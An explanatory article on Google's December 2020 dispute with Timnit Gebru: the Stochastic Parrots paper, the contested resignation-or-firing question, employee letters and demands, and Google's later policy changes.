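# The Google Brain Women and Allies letter of December 2020 and the dispute over Timnit Gebru's exit

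## The letter and the events behind it

In December 2020 Google ended the employment of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led the company's Ethical AI team. This followed a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google had ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors, and she had fought the order. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, then told staff that the paper had failed publication review, the company's internal check on papers before submission to a conference or journal, and that Gebru had resigned. Gebru said that Google had fired her. Employees contested both of Dean's statements in several letters over the next two weeks. One letter is attributed to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal group at Google's deep-learning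 lab, whose members reputedly wrote it to challenge Dean's account.

Gebru trained as an electrical engineer and worked on audio circuits at Apple, then moved into computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, during her doctorate at Stanford. As Simonite recounted in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (WIRED, 2021), her best-known work before Google was Gender Shades, a 2018 project with Joy Buolamwini of MIT. They found that commercial software from companies including IBM and Microsoft identified the gender of white men's faces almost perfectly but did badly on Black women's. Gebru joined Google that September. Several women who had worked at Google Brain had told her that the company was hostile to women and people of colour, and she considered turning the job down until Margaret Mitchell offered to co-lead the Ethical AI team with her.

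Mitchell, a specialist in software that generates language from images, had started that team in late 2017. By 2020 it had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. Both leads reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Google Brain researcher whom they came to regard as an ally. Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research who ranked above Bengio, ordered the paper withdrawn. Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, ran Google Research as a whole, and Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive.

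### Brain Women and Allies

The group was, as far as anyone has described it, an email list of women at Google Brain and colleagues who supported them. CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase as it sends demands* calls it an "internal mailing list", and the organisers of the December petition, quoted in ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*, called it "a Google Brain diversity and inclusion mailing list". Neither description mentions officers or a spokesperson who could have written a letter in the group's name. Dean told Google Research staff that "hundreds of you" had received Gebru's message to the list, according to his email as published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

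Gebru had come to management's notice through this list once before. In November 2018, two months into her job, she joined thousands of Google employees in a walkout over the company's treatment of women. The New York Times had just reported that Google paid $90 million in severance to an executive accused of sexual harassment. When subscribers discussed the protest on the list, Gebru wrote about "toxic men" at her new workplace and the lack of women in senior positions. Dean and a human resources representative called her to a short meeting about what she had written.

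According to Simonite, more meetings followed, this time with Mitchell. Mitchell alleged that performance reviews had unfairly branded her as uncollaborative and kept her from getting promotions and raises. Gebru pointed to a man with less experience who had recently joined Google Brain at a more senior level. Dean said he would look into both claims. Gebru then got a promotion and was told that the hiring committee had not seen all of her résumé, an explanation she found dubious. Dean let Mitchell change supervisors. Speaking up on the list had brought some results, but Gebru later wrote that she had been harassed after posting her stories there, that the list had then become moderated, and that she had stopped writing to it.

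In 2019 Gebru, Mitchell and two others circulated an internal document which said that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags" and that senior managers dismissed complaints of inequality as "temper tantrums". In the summer of 2020 she got into a heated exchange on a different list for new AI papers, after colleagues ignored her warning that a new text-generating system could produce racist and sexist language. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and made some people avoid her. Gebru did not deny that the exchange was heated, but said it had been productive in the end.

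### The paper

That warning was close to the subject of the paper. In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models without inviting anyone from their team. The same month Gebru asked Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of the team. They called the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the parrot stands for a system that repeats language without knowing what it implies. Google had a commercial stake in the subject because its search engine already used its own language model, BERT.

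The paper is a survey of earlier work, with no new experiments, and its draft listed 128 references. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* gives the fullest summary of that draft, based on a copy that Bender supplied. The draft first discussed cost and energy use. It cited estimates by Emma Strubell and collaborators that training BERT once produced the equivalent of 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, close to a return flight between New York and San Francisco, and that training one model with an automated search over network designs would have produced 626,155 pounds, more than 400 times as much. It argued that rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest. It also argued that text gathered from the whole internet contains racist and sexist language, underrepresents people who write little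 online, and lags behind movements such as Black Lives Matter that try to change how people speak. Nobody can audit a collection of that size, it said, and "undocumented training data perpetuates harm without recourse". Another concern was that spending on ever larger models drew effort away from systems that might achieve understanding, or that might do well with smaller and better-chosen data. Finally, the draft warned that people take fluent text for a sign of understanding, which makes the models useful for spreading misinformation and makes their errors dangerous. As an example, it gave the case of a Palestinian man whom police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" in Arabic into Hebrew as "attack them".

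Few of those points were new to specialists. An academic who read the submitted version called it "middle of the road", and Mitchell had expected readers to find it boring. The paper came out in 2021 with her name changed to "Shmargaret Shmitchell". *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) connects the change to Google's demand that its researchers take their names off the paper.

### The letters of December 2020

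Searches of the press coverage found neither a copy of the Brain Women and Allies letter nor a report that quotes it, so its date, signatories, addressees and wording are unknown. The coverage names the group only as the recipient of Gebru's own email. Gebru made the name public on the night she lost her job, when she tweeted that Dean had fired her "for my email to Brain women and Allies", as quoted by TechTarget. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, repeated it the next day. Simonite, whose account follows the affair into the spring of 2021, reports that Gebru wrote to the list but mentions no letter from it.

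The name may come from a mix-up. Platformer wrote that Gebru "sent a letter" to the list, which someone could have carelessly shortened to "a Google Brain Women and Allies letter". Authorship of the real letters did get confused in those weeks. The Hill, in *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*, attributed a statement by Gebru's team to the activist group whose account posted it. Members of the list may also have written something that never circulated outside Google, but the available sources don't settle the question.

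Five other documents are much better sourced. Platformer printed Gebru's list email and Dean's reply to staff in full, and VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) gives the date of Gebru's email. Google Walkout for Real Change, a group that grew out of the 2018 protest, posted the petition and the team's rebuttal on its public account. Bloomberg's *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) first reported the Ethical AI team's demands, and CNN then obtained a copy of the demands and confirmed that it was authentic.

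| Date (2020) | Document | Author | Addressee | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Gebru's list email | Timnit Gebru | Brain Women and Allies list | To protest against the handling of her paper and urge colleagues to change tactics on diversity |
| 3 December | Dean's email | Jeff Dean | Google Research staff; Dean later posted it online | To give management's account of the paper and of Gebru's exit |
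| 3 December | The petition | Google Walkout for Real Change, with employees and outsiders signing | Google Research leadership, in public | To denounce the exit and ask for an explanation and a commitment to research integrity |
| 7 December | The team's rebuttal | Gebru's team | The public | To dispute Dean's account, including the claim that Gebru resigned |
| 16 December | "The Future of Ethical AI at Google Research" | The Ethical AI team; Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist, sent it | Sundar Pichai | To demand new policies and changes in leadership |

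### Gebru's list email and the petition

Gebru wrote to the list on a Tuesday, the same day she sent Kacholia a separate message setting conditions for staying at Google. People have often confused the two. In the list email, she set no conditions, did not mention leaving, and did not give the paper's title or subject.

The letter opens with hiring. Two colleagues were drafting a document, with contributions from Gebru, about the small share of women among the organisation's recruits that year, around 14% by Gebru's figure. She wrote that Bengio had reached 39% though he had "zero incentive" to do so. She therefore advised colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She said that nobody knew where the diversity targets came from and that Google never met them. Offers of mentoring missed the point, she argued, because the problem was the working environment.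 She also wrote that anyone who argued for underrepresented colleagues annoyed other leaders and could expect worse ratings for it.

The middle of the email asks the reader to imagine going through what happened with the paper. You tell the public relations and policy staff about the paper before you write it, then send a draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. Two months pass without any comments from those staff. Then a meeting appears in your calendar at about two hours' notice, and your manager's manager tells you to retract the paper within days. When you ask why, you are told that your manager can read you the reasons from a "privileged and confidential document", but you aren't allowed to know who wrote it. Gebru called this silencing and said it broke the "nothing about us without us" principles that she and her colleagues had discussed.

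She also wrote that she and another woman had once hired lawyers against Google, and that she received an "impact award" the next day. Simonite reports what seems to be the background. The two women had warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After Google dismissed the man, his lawyers accused the women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to find their own counsel. Google told Bloomberg that it began investigating as soon as it received reports about the man, and that he left before the investigation ended.

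In closing, Gebru suggested holding leaders accountable instead, and "thinking through what types of pressures can also be applied from the outside". Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, the group of Black members of the US Congress, which she believed had first forced technology companies to publish their diversity figures.

Dean described all this to staff as a message "telling you to stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That description exaggerates, but it has some basis. Gebru told people to stop writing documents and offered another way to pursue the same ends. But she also dismissed the company's diversity targets and its talk of mentoring as things that "don't matter", and a manager responsible for those programmes could fairly read that as a call to give up on them. She was writing out of fatigue as much as strategy. Two weeks later she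 told MIT Technology Review that she had written "a million documents about a million diversity-related things" at Google, and that managers would hold meetings with her, not listen, and then ask for more meetings.

The petition described Gebru's treatment as "unprecedented research censorship". Employees signed through an internal Google link and outsiders through a separate route, according to *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*, an alphabetworkers newsletter on worker organising at the company. Within days, more than 1,400 Google staff and 1,900 others had signed. By 15 December, the petition had signatures from over 2,600 employees and 4,300 people from universities, industry and civil society. The last reported count was nearly 2,700 employees and over 4,300 others.

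## Whether Gebru resigned or was fired

### The messages of 1 and 2 December

Gebru was on holiday, driving across the United States, when Kacholia emailed her on Monday 30 November to ask her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the Google employees' names from it. The Friday before, Gebru had sent Kacholia six pages of answers to the internal criticisms of the paper, and she told MIT Technology Review that Kacholia had not engaged with them at all.

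On Tuesday Gebru offered Kacholia a deal. According to Simonite, she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. If Google refused, she would leave once she had time to make sure her team wouldn't be too destabilised. She didn't set a date; The Next Web (2020) quotes her as saying she would "work on a last date".

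Simonite and NPR both say this offer came before that day's email to the Brain Women and Allies list. Silicon UK says she set conditions only after the email went out, but it was relaying other outlets' reporting, and Simonite's later and much more detailed account is the better source.

Gebru had reached Austin, Texas, by Wednesday night. One of her direct reports messaged her, "You resigned??", and she then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia rejected the conditions ("We cannot agree as you are requesting") and accepted what she called Gebru's resignation. She wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" because parts of the email Gebru had sent "last night" reflected "behavior that is inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", as quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. Gebru said on Twitter that Google cut off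 her corporate account immediately.

Gebru's staff heard the news before she did. According to VentureBeat, Gebru said that they had received an email saying her resignation had been accepted, and that she had not offered one. CTV News reports that, in tweets after the one that blamed Dean, she explained that nobody at Google had explicitly told her she was fired. Mitchell, who had received a copy of Gebru's offer to Kacholia, wrote that Gebru "didn't even mention resignation" in it. If both women are right, neither Gebru nor Google stated in writing that she was resigning or being fired, and the dispute is over whether their two messages amounted to a resignation or a firing.

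### Google's case

Dean gave the company's account to Google Research staff on Thursday morning in an email that Platformer published. He wrote that Gebru had set "a number of conditions" for continuing to work at Google, including that it disclose the exact feedback on the paper and the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted about it. If Google didn't meet them, he wrote, she would "leave Google and work on an end date". He added, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

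Dean and Gebru largely agree on the basic facts. He described her as working on "an end date", and she described herself as working on "a last date". She raised the subject of leaving in a written message to a vice president and tied it to terms that Google was free to refuse. According to The Hill, she explained that without more discussion of the paper and its handling, she would plan to resign after a transition period. NPR, which covered her side at length, still wrote that she "threatened to resign".

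Mitchell's version is hard to accept as it stands. Mitchell tweeted that Google was wrong to say Gebru had offered a choice between meeting her demands and losing her, but Gebru's own account describes something very like that choice. The absence of the word "resign" does little to support Mitchell's version, because an offer to work on a last date is almost certainly about leaving.

Dean's account is weak where it moves from "would leave" to "decision to resign". Someone who says she will leave if her employer refuses her terms has stated an intention, and people who make such threats often change their minds when the refusal comes. Dean's email also leaves out the time Gebru wanted for her team and her offer to take her name off the paper, which was a concession to Google on the point in dispute. These omissions make her message sound more like an ultimatum than it seems to have been. Kacholia's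 reply also counts against the idea that Google was simply carrying out Gebru's wishes. She wrote that the end should come "faster" than Gebru's email reflected, so she knew that Gebru had not meant to leave that day.

### Her colleagues' case

No copy of the group's letter was available, so this account of the employees' side relies mainly on the petition, the team's rebuttal and Mitchell's tweets. The petition's organisers said the claim that Gebru had resigned was false. ITPro quotes them as saying that the executives had told her "her termination was immediate" and had cited the list email "as pretext". Members of her team began using their own word, "resignated", for what had happened to her.

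The best evidence for those who say Gebru was fired is the timing. Gebru had proposed to agree a date, and Google picked one without her. "Instead of being like, 'OK let's talk,'" she told NPR, the company's answer was "Nope, bye". She also told MIT Technology Review that the executives had gone around Bengio, her manager and the obvious person to arrange a departure with. If so, he is unlikely to have settled a last day with her. By ending her employment immediately, Google removed the transition period she had offered to protect her staff, along with any chance for either side to back down.

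The other part of the case is the reason Kacholia gave. An employer doesn't need to find fault with someone to accept their resignation. Kacholia did find fault with Gebru, as employers usually do when they dismiss someone, and it was over the list email, not the offer.

On a literal reading, though, Kacholia gave the list email as the reason for the speed of the exit and Gebru's conditions as the reason for the exit itself. If an employee gives notice and her employer then makes her leave the same day over something she did afterward, many people would still say that she resigned. That describes Gebru's case only if she had given notice. If she had made a threat that was still open to negotiation, there was no agreed exit to speed up, and Google's message ended her job. The second reading fits the messages better, because Gebru had set no date and had asked for an answer to her terms. But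 she did raise the possibility of leaving, and "fired" on its own leaves that out.

### The California rule

California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a cause, so Google did not need a resignation to part with Gebru. The state's Employment Development Department (EDD) decides claims for unemployment benefits. Its guidance *Voluntary Quit VQ 135* treats a separation as a discharge if the employer sends the employee away before the date of a "previously announced voluntary leaving" and the employee loses wages as a result.

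Two decisions by the state's appeals board illustrate the rule. In one, a woman gave notice on 24 October that she would leave on 15 November, but her employer let her work only until 31 October. The board held that the employer had discharged her, because she had lost two weeks' wages. In the other, an employee gave notice on 21 December that they would leave at the end of the month. The employer ended the work on 26 December but paid wages up to the announced date, and the board ruled it a voluntary quit.

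The rule is narrow. California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 5* ties it to section 1256 of the state's Unemployment Insurance Code, which denies benefits to people who leave their most recent work voluntarily and without good cause. A finding under this rule that Google discharged Gebru would have helped her claim benefits, but it would not have shown that Google broke the law or had a bad reason. It is unclear how much her colleagues relied on the rule. The argument in the published quotations from the petition is based on the executives' messages to Gebru, and the quotations don't mention state law.

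It is awkward to apply to her case because it assumes an announced departure date, and she had not announced one. If her offer did count as notice, Google cut short a transition of unknown length, and whether she resigned or was fired would depend on whether Google paid her for that time, which none of the coverage reports.

If the offer didn't count as notice, the agency would apply its general test of who was the "moving party", meaning the person who set off the chain of events that ended the job. Google could argue that Gebru did this with her conditions. But under the guidance, when neither side wants to continue, the moving party is the one who first acts to sever the relationship, and officials should give "little if any consideration" to who started the conversation. Gebru has the better claim on this test because, although she started the conversation about leaving, Google was the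 first to act.

The most useful precedent for Google involves a woman who resigned with effect from whenever her employer found a replacement. After three days' absence, she phoned on 26 June to say that she would be back the next day. The employer told her not to come and said it would handle her work, although the replacement did not start until 2 July. The board held that she had left voluntarily. A resignation can therefore still count as one when it depends on something the employer controls, and the employer in this case also had some freedom over the timing. But the case only loosely parallels Gebru's, because the woman had already decided to go and only the date was open, whereas Gebru had said that she would stay if Google met her terms. In another decision, the board said that an employer may take a "clear and unequivocal resignation" at face value, but Gebru's email is hard to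 describe that way.

In another case before the board, a man left a meeting thinking that the company's president had discharged him, while the president thought that he had quit. The man remembered the president saying that they "should part company". The board decided that neither side was the moving party and let the man keep his eligibility. It limited this reasoning to cases where both beliefs are reasonable, so the ruling may not fit Gebru's exit even if the two situations look alike. Kacholia's remark about the timing makes it difficult to argue that Google misunderstood when Gebru meant to leave, but Google could still say that it misunderstood whether she meant to leave.

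No court or agency seems to have settled the matter. Simonite, whose account runs to June 2021, mentions no lawsuit, benefits claim or ruling over how Gebru's job ended. A separate federal case against Google became public at about the time of her exit. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American workers' right to organise, accused the company of illegally firing employees and spying on them. Rappler reports that the complaint grew out of the dismissal of four other workers a year earlier.

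### Gebru's conduct as a manager

Some people at Google thought Gebru had brought her exit on herself. The researcher who told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm" was talking about her arguments with colleagues in general, and such critics could now cite the list email as another example. Many employers would react badly to a manager sending such a message.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that when she was about to become a manager, Bengio had to pass on a question from senior people: "Does she know that she can get fired for things?" They also wanted to know whether she understood that a manager has to represent Google. She said she asked other managers at her level about their promotions, and none had faced such questions. Google declined to comment on the interview. If her account is accurate, leaders had linked her outspokenness with dismissal well before December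 2020.

Gebru's conduct may bear on whether a dismissal was justified, but it doesn't settle whether she resigned or was fired. The more Google relies on the list email to explain its decision, the more that decision looks like a dismissal. Simonite found that even people who thought Gebru had behaved in ways unbecoming of a corporate researcher saw the company's response as "ham-handed". Ifeoma Ozoma, a friend of Gebru's who had also worked at Google, doubted that conduct was the real reason. She told NPR that Google would not have let a white man go for similar behaviour.

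### Pichai's description of the exit

Pichai wrote to all staff on 9 December, a week after Kacholia's email, and avoided both disputed words. He referred to "Dr. Gebru's departure", according to Newser's *Google CEO's Apology Doesn't Cut It*, and apologised that it had led some employees to question their place at the company. He also wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman and leader had "left Google unhappily", and he promised to review the circumstances.

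Critics immediately objected to the wording. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called it "a weird way to say 'fired'". Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, complained that Pichai had presented the firing as "something akin to a weather event", when "real people did this". Gebru objected more to Pichai's statement that the review would consider "de-escalation strategies". She thought this portrayed her as an "angry Black woman" whom managers needed to calm down.

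Pichai's word "left" is compatible with either account, and he may have chosen it for that reason, with an inquiry about to start and thousands of signatures on the petition. He neither repeated nor withdrew Dean's claim that Gebru had decided to resign. In June 2021, Google still said that she had resigned.

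## What employees demanded and what Google changed

Without the text of the Brain Women and Allies letter, we don't know what demands it contained, if any. The known demands come from the petition of 3 December 2020 and the Ethical AI team's letter to Pichai of 16 December. VentureBeat, which obtained a copy of the team's letter, reported that it endorsed statements of support for Gebru from two other staff groups, Google's Black Researchers group and its DEI Working Group. VentureBeat doesn't mention a statement from Brain Women and Allies.

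### The demands

The petition made three demands, which did not include giving Gebru her job back. *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, a later student pledge by the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants, reproduces them in full. The first was that Dean, Kacholia and everyone else who had helped to block the paper meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they had reached that decision. The second was that Google account for the decision to the public. The third was that Google Research make an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom", with clear guidelines on how it would review research.

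In a letter, the Ethical AI team asked Google to offer Gebru a post at a higher level than her old one, and asked Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her. The team also wanted Kacholia removed from its reporting line because she had gone around Bengio and acted "without warning rather than engaging in dialogue", as quoted in NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted*. It asked management to take racial literacy training and stop calling the exit a resignation. It also asked Google not to punish anyone who had supported Gebru, and said the company had a history of marginalising such people "without outright firing them".

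VentureBeat's copy of the letter includes demands that other outlets left out. The team wanted to keep Bengio as its manager, and it wanted Google to maintain and strengthen the team and to clarify by the end of March 2021 how it reviewed papers on sensitive topics. It also asked for a public guarantee of research integrity, including in areas where Google had money at stake, such as large language models and JFT-300, a Google dataset of more than a billion labelled images.

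| Demand | Made by | Google's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the paper's rejection to the Ethical AI team | Petition | Dean and Kacholia met researchers in December 2020 | Partly met at most |
| Give a public account | Petition and team | Dean posted his email online; Pichai ordered an inquiry | Google withheld the findings |
| Guarantee research integrity and set clear review rules | Petition and team | New guidance in February 2021 | A larger role for lawyers; no known guarantee |
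| Remove Kacholia from the reporting line | Team | Google put the team under Marian Croak | Met |
| Keep Bengio as manager | Team | The same reorganisation | Not met; Bengio resigned in April 2021 |
| Apologise to Gebru | Team | Dean expressed regret to staff | Not met |
| Offer Gebru a higher post | Team | None reported | Not met |
| Stop calling the exit a resignation | Team | Pichai wrote of a "departure" | Not met; Google still called it a resignation in June 2021 |
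| Give management racial literacy training | Team | Other diversity measures | No report that it took place |
| Protect Gebru's supporters from retaliation | Team | Google suspended and then dismissed Mitchell | Disputed |
| Maintain and strengthen the team | Team | A new centre for responsible AI | The team lost both leads and had no replacements by April 2021 |

### The inquiry and the apology

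In his memo of 9 December, Pichai promised an inquiry into where Google could have "led a more respectful process", CTV News reported. Gebru replied that the memo had "no plans for accountability", according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020).

A Google spokesperson told VentureBeat that outside lawyers carried out the investigation. On 19 February 2021, Google told employees the investigation was over. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that the company declined to say what it had found, and no later publication of the findings has come to light. An inquiry could have shown who made the decisions and whether they had followed Google's own rules. Four months after the investigation closed, Simonite still could not establish exactly who had decided to block the paper.

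Employees had some chance to question the executives. A few days after Gebru's exit, Dean and Kacholia met a group of researchers and the Black Googlers Network, with Marian Croak, another vice president, as moderator, according to Fortune (2021). Google also said that Dean had held large meetings and emailed the whole research organisation several times. But Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reported complaints inside the company that he had not responded to requests for one-to-one conversations. It is unclear whether any of these meetings covered the paper in as much detail as the petitioners wanted. Alex Hanna, who had sent the team's letter to Pichai, later wrote with Dylan Baker in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022) that management had stayed silent when employees presented evidence against what Dean had told staff about the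 paper's review.

In a memo on the day the inquiry closed, Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry for that. He also regretted that Gebru's exit had led some people to question their place at the company. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) and Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021) attribute the memo to Pichai, but Axios and CNN both obtained copies and name Dean as the author.

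The memo fell short of what the team had asked for. Dean apologised for how Google had handled the exit and for its effect on colleagues, but not for the decision itself. Bloomberg pointed out that he did not apologise directly to Gebru, and none of the coverage reports an apology from Kacholia. Mitchell had drafted an apology for Dean to use. One employee called the memo "a non-apology" in CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*.

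### Croak's appointment

Google met the team's demand about Kacholia. On 18 February it announced that Croak, a vice president of engineering, would run a new centre for responsible AI within Google Research. Ten teams, including Ethical AI, would report to her, with about 100 researchers in total according to VentureBeat. A person familiar with the change told Bloomberg that Kacholia would no longer oversee them.

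Google did not present bringing its fairness teams together as a concession. One of VentureBeat's sources, who thought the idea made sense, said the company had discussed it before Gebru's exit. The dispute probably sped up the move, since Google was trying to calm the groups involved, but the available evidence doesn't show that the letter caused it.

The team had reasons to be wary of the new arrangement. Croak reported to Dean, who therefore kept his authority over the group that wanted him to apologise. In its letter, the team had warned that companies sometimes use reorganisations to move employees who speak up under different managers. Axios reported that the company was still blindsiding team members, and news of Croak's appointment reached the press the night before Google announced it to staff.

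Croak was a Black executive known for pioneering work on internet telephony, with no direct background in AI ethics. Before the dispute began, Gebru had mentioned the Stochastic Parrots paper to her, and Croak had said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy. In a video about her appointment, Croak said the field had "quite a lot of conflict" and that she wanted a more diplomatic conversation.

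Two months later the Ethical AI team still had no leads. Managers had said that they would replace Gebru and Mitchell at some point, and Hanna told Bloomberg that the team was "in a holding pattern". Google replied to such criticism by saying that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and more than 200 publications in a year. Those figures may well be accurate, but they cover the whole company, and employees had demanded that Google strengthen this particular team, which had been more independent of Google's products than the others.

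### The new rules for sensitive research

Dean promised researchers firmer guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other specialists. One of Dean's February memos also gave the legal department a permanent role in sensitive research, Bloomberg reported, and some researchers thought lawyers now had too large a part in their work. Dean told the ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he expected them to discuss existing remedies, not to invent new ones.

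Gebru had faced objections from people she could not identify, and a written rule about whom to consult is an improvement on that. A company also has good reason to take legal advice before its staff publish about its products. But the employees had asked for clear rules to protect critical research, and these rules gave more influence to the people most likely to object to it.

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had changed another paper on large language models after Gebru's exit. He wrote that the edits played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology, and he compared them to "Big Brother stepping in". His complaint came before the February guidance, so it is evidence of the problem but doesn't show whether the guidance helped.

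Another study went ahead under the new rules. In 2020 Gebru had wanted to examine whether pedestrian-detection data released by Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, worked equally well for people of different skin tones. Her exit interrupted the study, which later resumed. Waymo was to review the results and decide whether the researchers could publish them. If it refused, the public might never learn the findings, so the arrangement fell well short of the guarantee the team wanted.

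### Diversity, retention and exits

Dean's memo contained three other measures. Google would evaluate employees at vice-president level and above partly on diversity and inclusion, more than double its employee-retention staff, and have human resources review "sensitive" exits. Axios reported that the diversity measure would affect executives' pay, while CNN mentioned only performance evaluations. Both may be right, since evaluations often influence pay, but the difference matters in judging how serious the measure was.

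The coverage doesn't show whether Google carried out the three changes it announced. It has no later figures for the retention staff and no example of a vice president whose rating suffered over diversity. It also doesn't report whether human resources used the new exit procedure for Mitchell, whom Google dismissed the day it announced the procedure. Google did appoint Croak, and researchers described working with the lawyers.

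In her list email, Gebru had complained that leaders faced no consequences for missing diversity targets. Simonite suggested that Google was perhaps quietly conceding the point by changing executives' reviews. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had based its diversity changes on the organisation's needs and had not made them in response to any one team. Gebru said that Google had adopted some of the things she "presumably got fired asking for", without holding anyone accountable.

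Dean's approval on diversity and inclusion among staff who reported to him fell by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%, according to internal poll data seen by Bloomberg. A majority still approved, so the Ethical AI team's anger was not universal in his organisation.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021, after she used an automated script to search her work email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, a few hours after Dean's memo. The company said a review had found several breaches of its code of conduct and security rules, and accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said in a press release that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

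These accounts are compatible. A person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that Mitchell was sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and to other addresses. Many companies would discipline a manager for that, whatever her motive, but two colleagues' emails about their own treatment don't sound much like business secrets. The coverage doesn't list the documents involved, so outsiders cannot tell how much else she took.

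The case for retaliation is mostly circumstantial. Mitchell had criticised the company in public, and VentureBeat reported that shortly before the investigation began she emailed Google that firing Gebru would be "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision". When Google suspended her access, the new Alphabet Workers Union, of which she was a member, said it was concerned about retaliation. Settling the question would require evidence of how Google treated other employees who copied files. Even if Google's account is accurate, Mitchell's dismissal removed the team's remaining lead two months after the team had asked for protection.

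### Departures and lost sponsorship

David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned publicly over its treatment of Gebru. AI News (2021) names another employee, Kannan, among those who felt unable to stay. Bengio resigned on 6 April after 14 years of AI work at Google and went to Apple. He did not answer Bloomberg's requests for comment, so it is an inference that he left because of the dispute, though a reasonable one given that the team wanted to keep him.

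Hanna and Dylan Baker left the Ethical AI team in February 2022. Hanna wrote in a letter that Google Research management had never recruited a Black woman as a research scientist before Gebru. Baker wrote that leaders no longer saw a reason to let employees influence the company's direction if that got in the way of growth. Both joined the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded in December 2021. The institute has raised more than $3.7 million from foundations, according to *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers.

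Google also lost standing at academic events. The organisers of FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that published the Stochastic Parrots paper, suspended the company's sponsorship around the start of March 2021. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant. In May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned both dismissals and raised concerns about continuing to accept Google Research's sponsorship. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI. Dean admitted in May that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

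By then the petition's organisers were looking beyond Google for help. In a letter published in March 2021, they asked academic conferences to reject papers that corporate lawyers had edited and to refuse money from companies that retaliated against ethics researchers. They also asked lawmakers for stronger whistleblower protection. Gebru had recommended something similar in her list email.

### Changes since 2021

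In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, and Dean became the company's chief scientist. A year later Pichai announced that the responsible AI teams would move from Google Research to Google DeepMind, changing the structure that Croak had taken over in 2021.

The publication rules have changed again. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was holding back some "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. The newspaper linked this to competition with other AI companies. The policy should not be treated as a result of the dispute over Gebru's paper, but researchers who want to publish now face an obstacle that employees did not foresee in their 2021 demands.

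Google's diversity policy has moved away from the February 2021 measures. In February 2025, the company told employees that it would stop setting hiring targets for underrepresented groups, and referred to court decisions and to presidential orders affecting federal contractors. Google had set those targets in the summer of 2020, before Gebru's exit. It is unclear from this change whether diversity still counts in vice presidents' evaluations, but it is harder to see what goals Google would judge them against. There is no comparable public evidence on whether Google kept the larger retention staff or the review of sensitive exits.

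Dean stayed at Google for more than five years after the inquiry. On 5 August 2026 the company announced he was leaving, after almost 27 years, to co-found Discovery Loop, a start-up that plans to use AI for research in fields such as chip design and drug discovery. No available records connect his departure with Gebru's.
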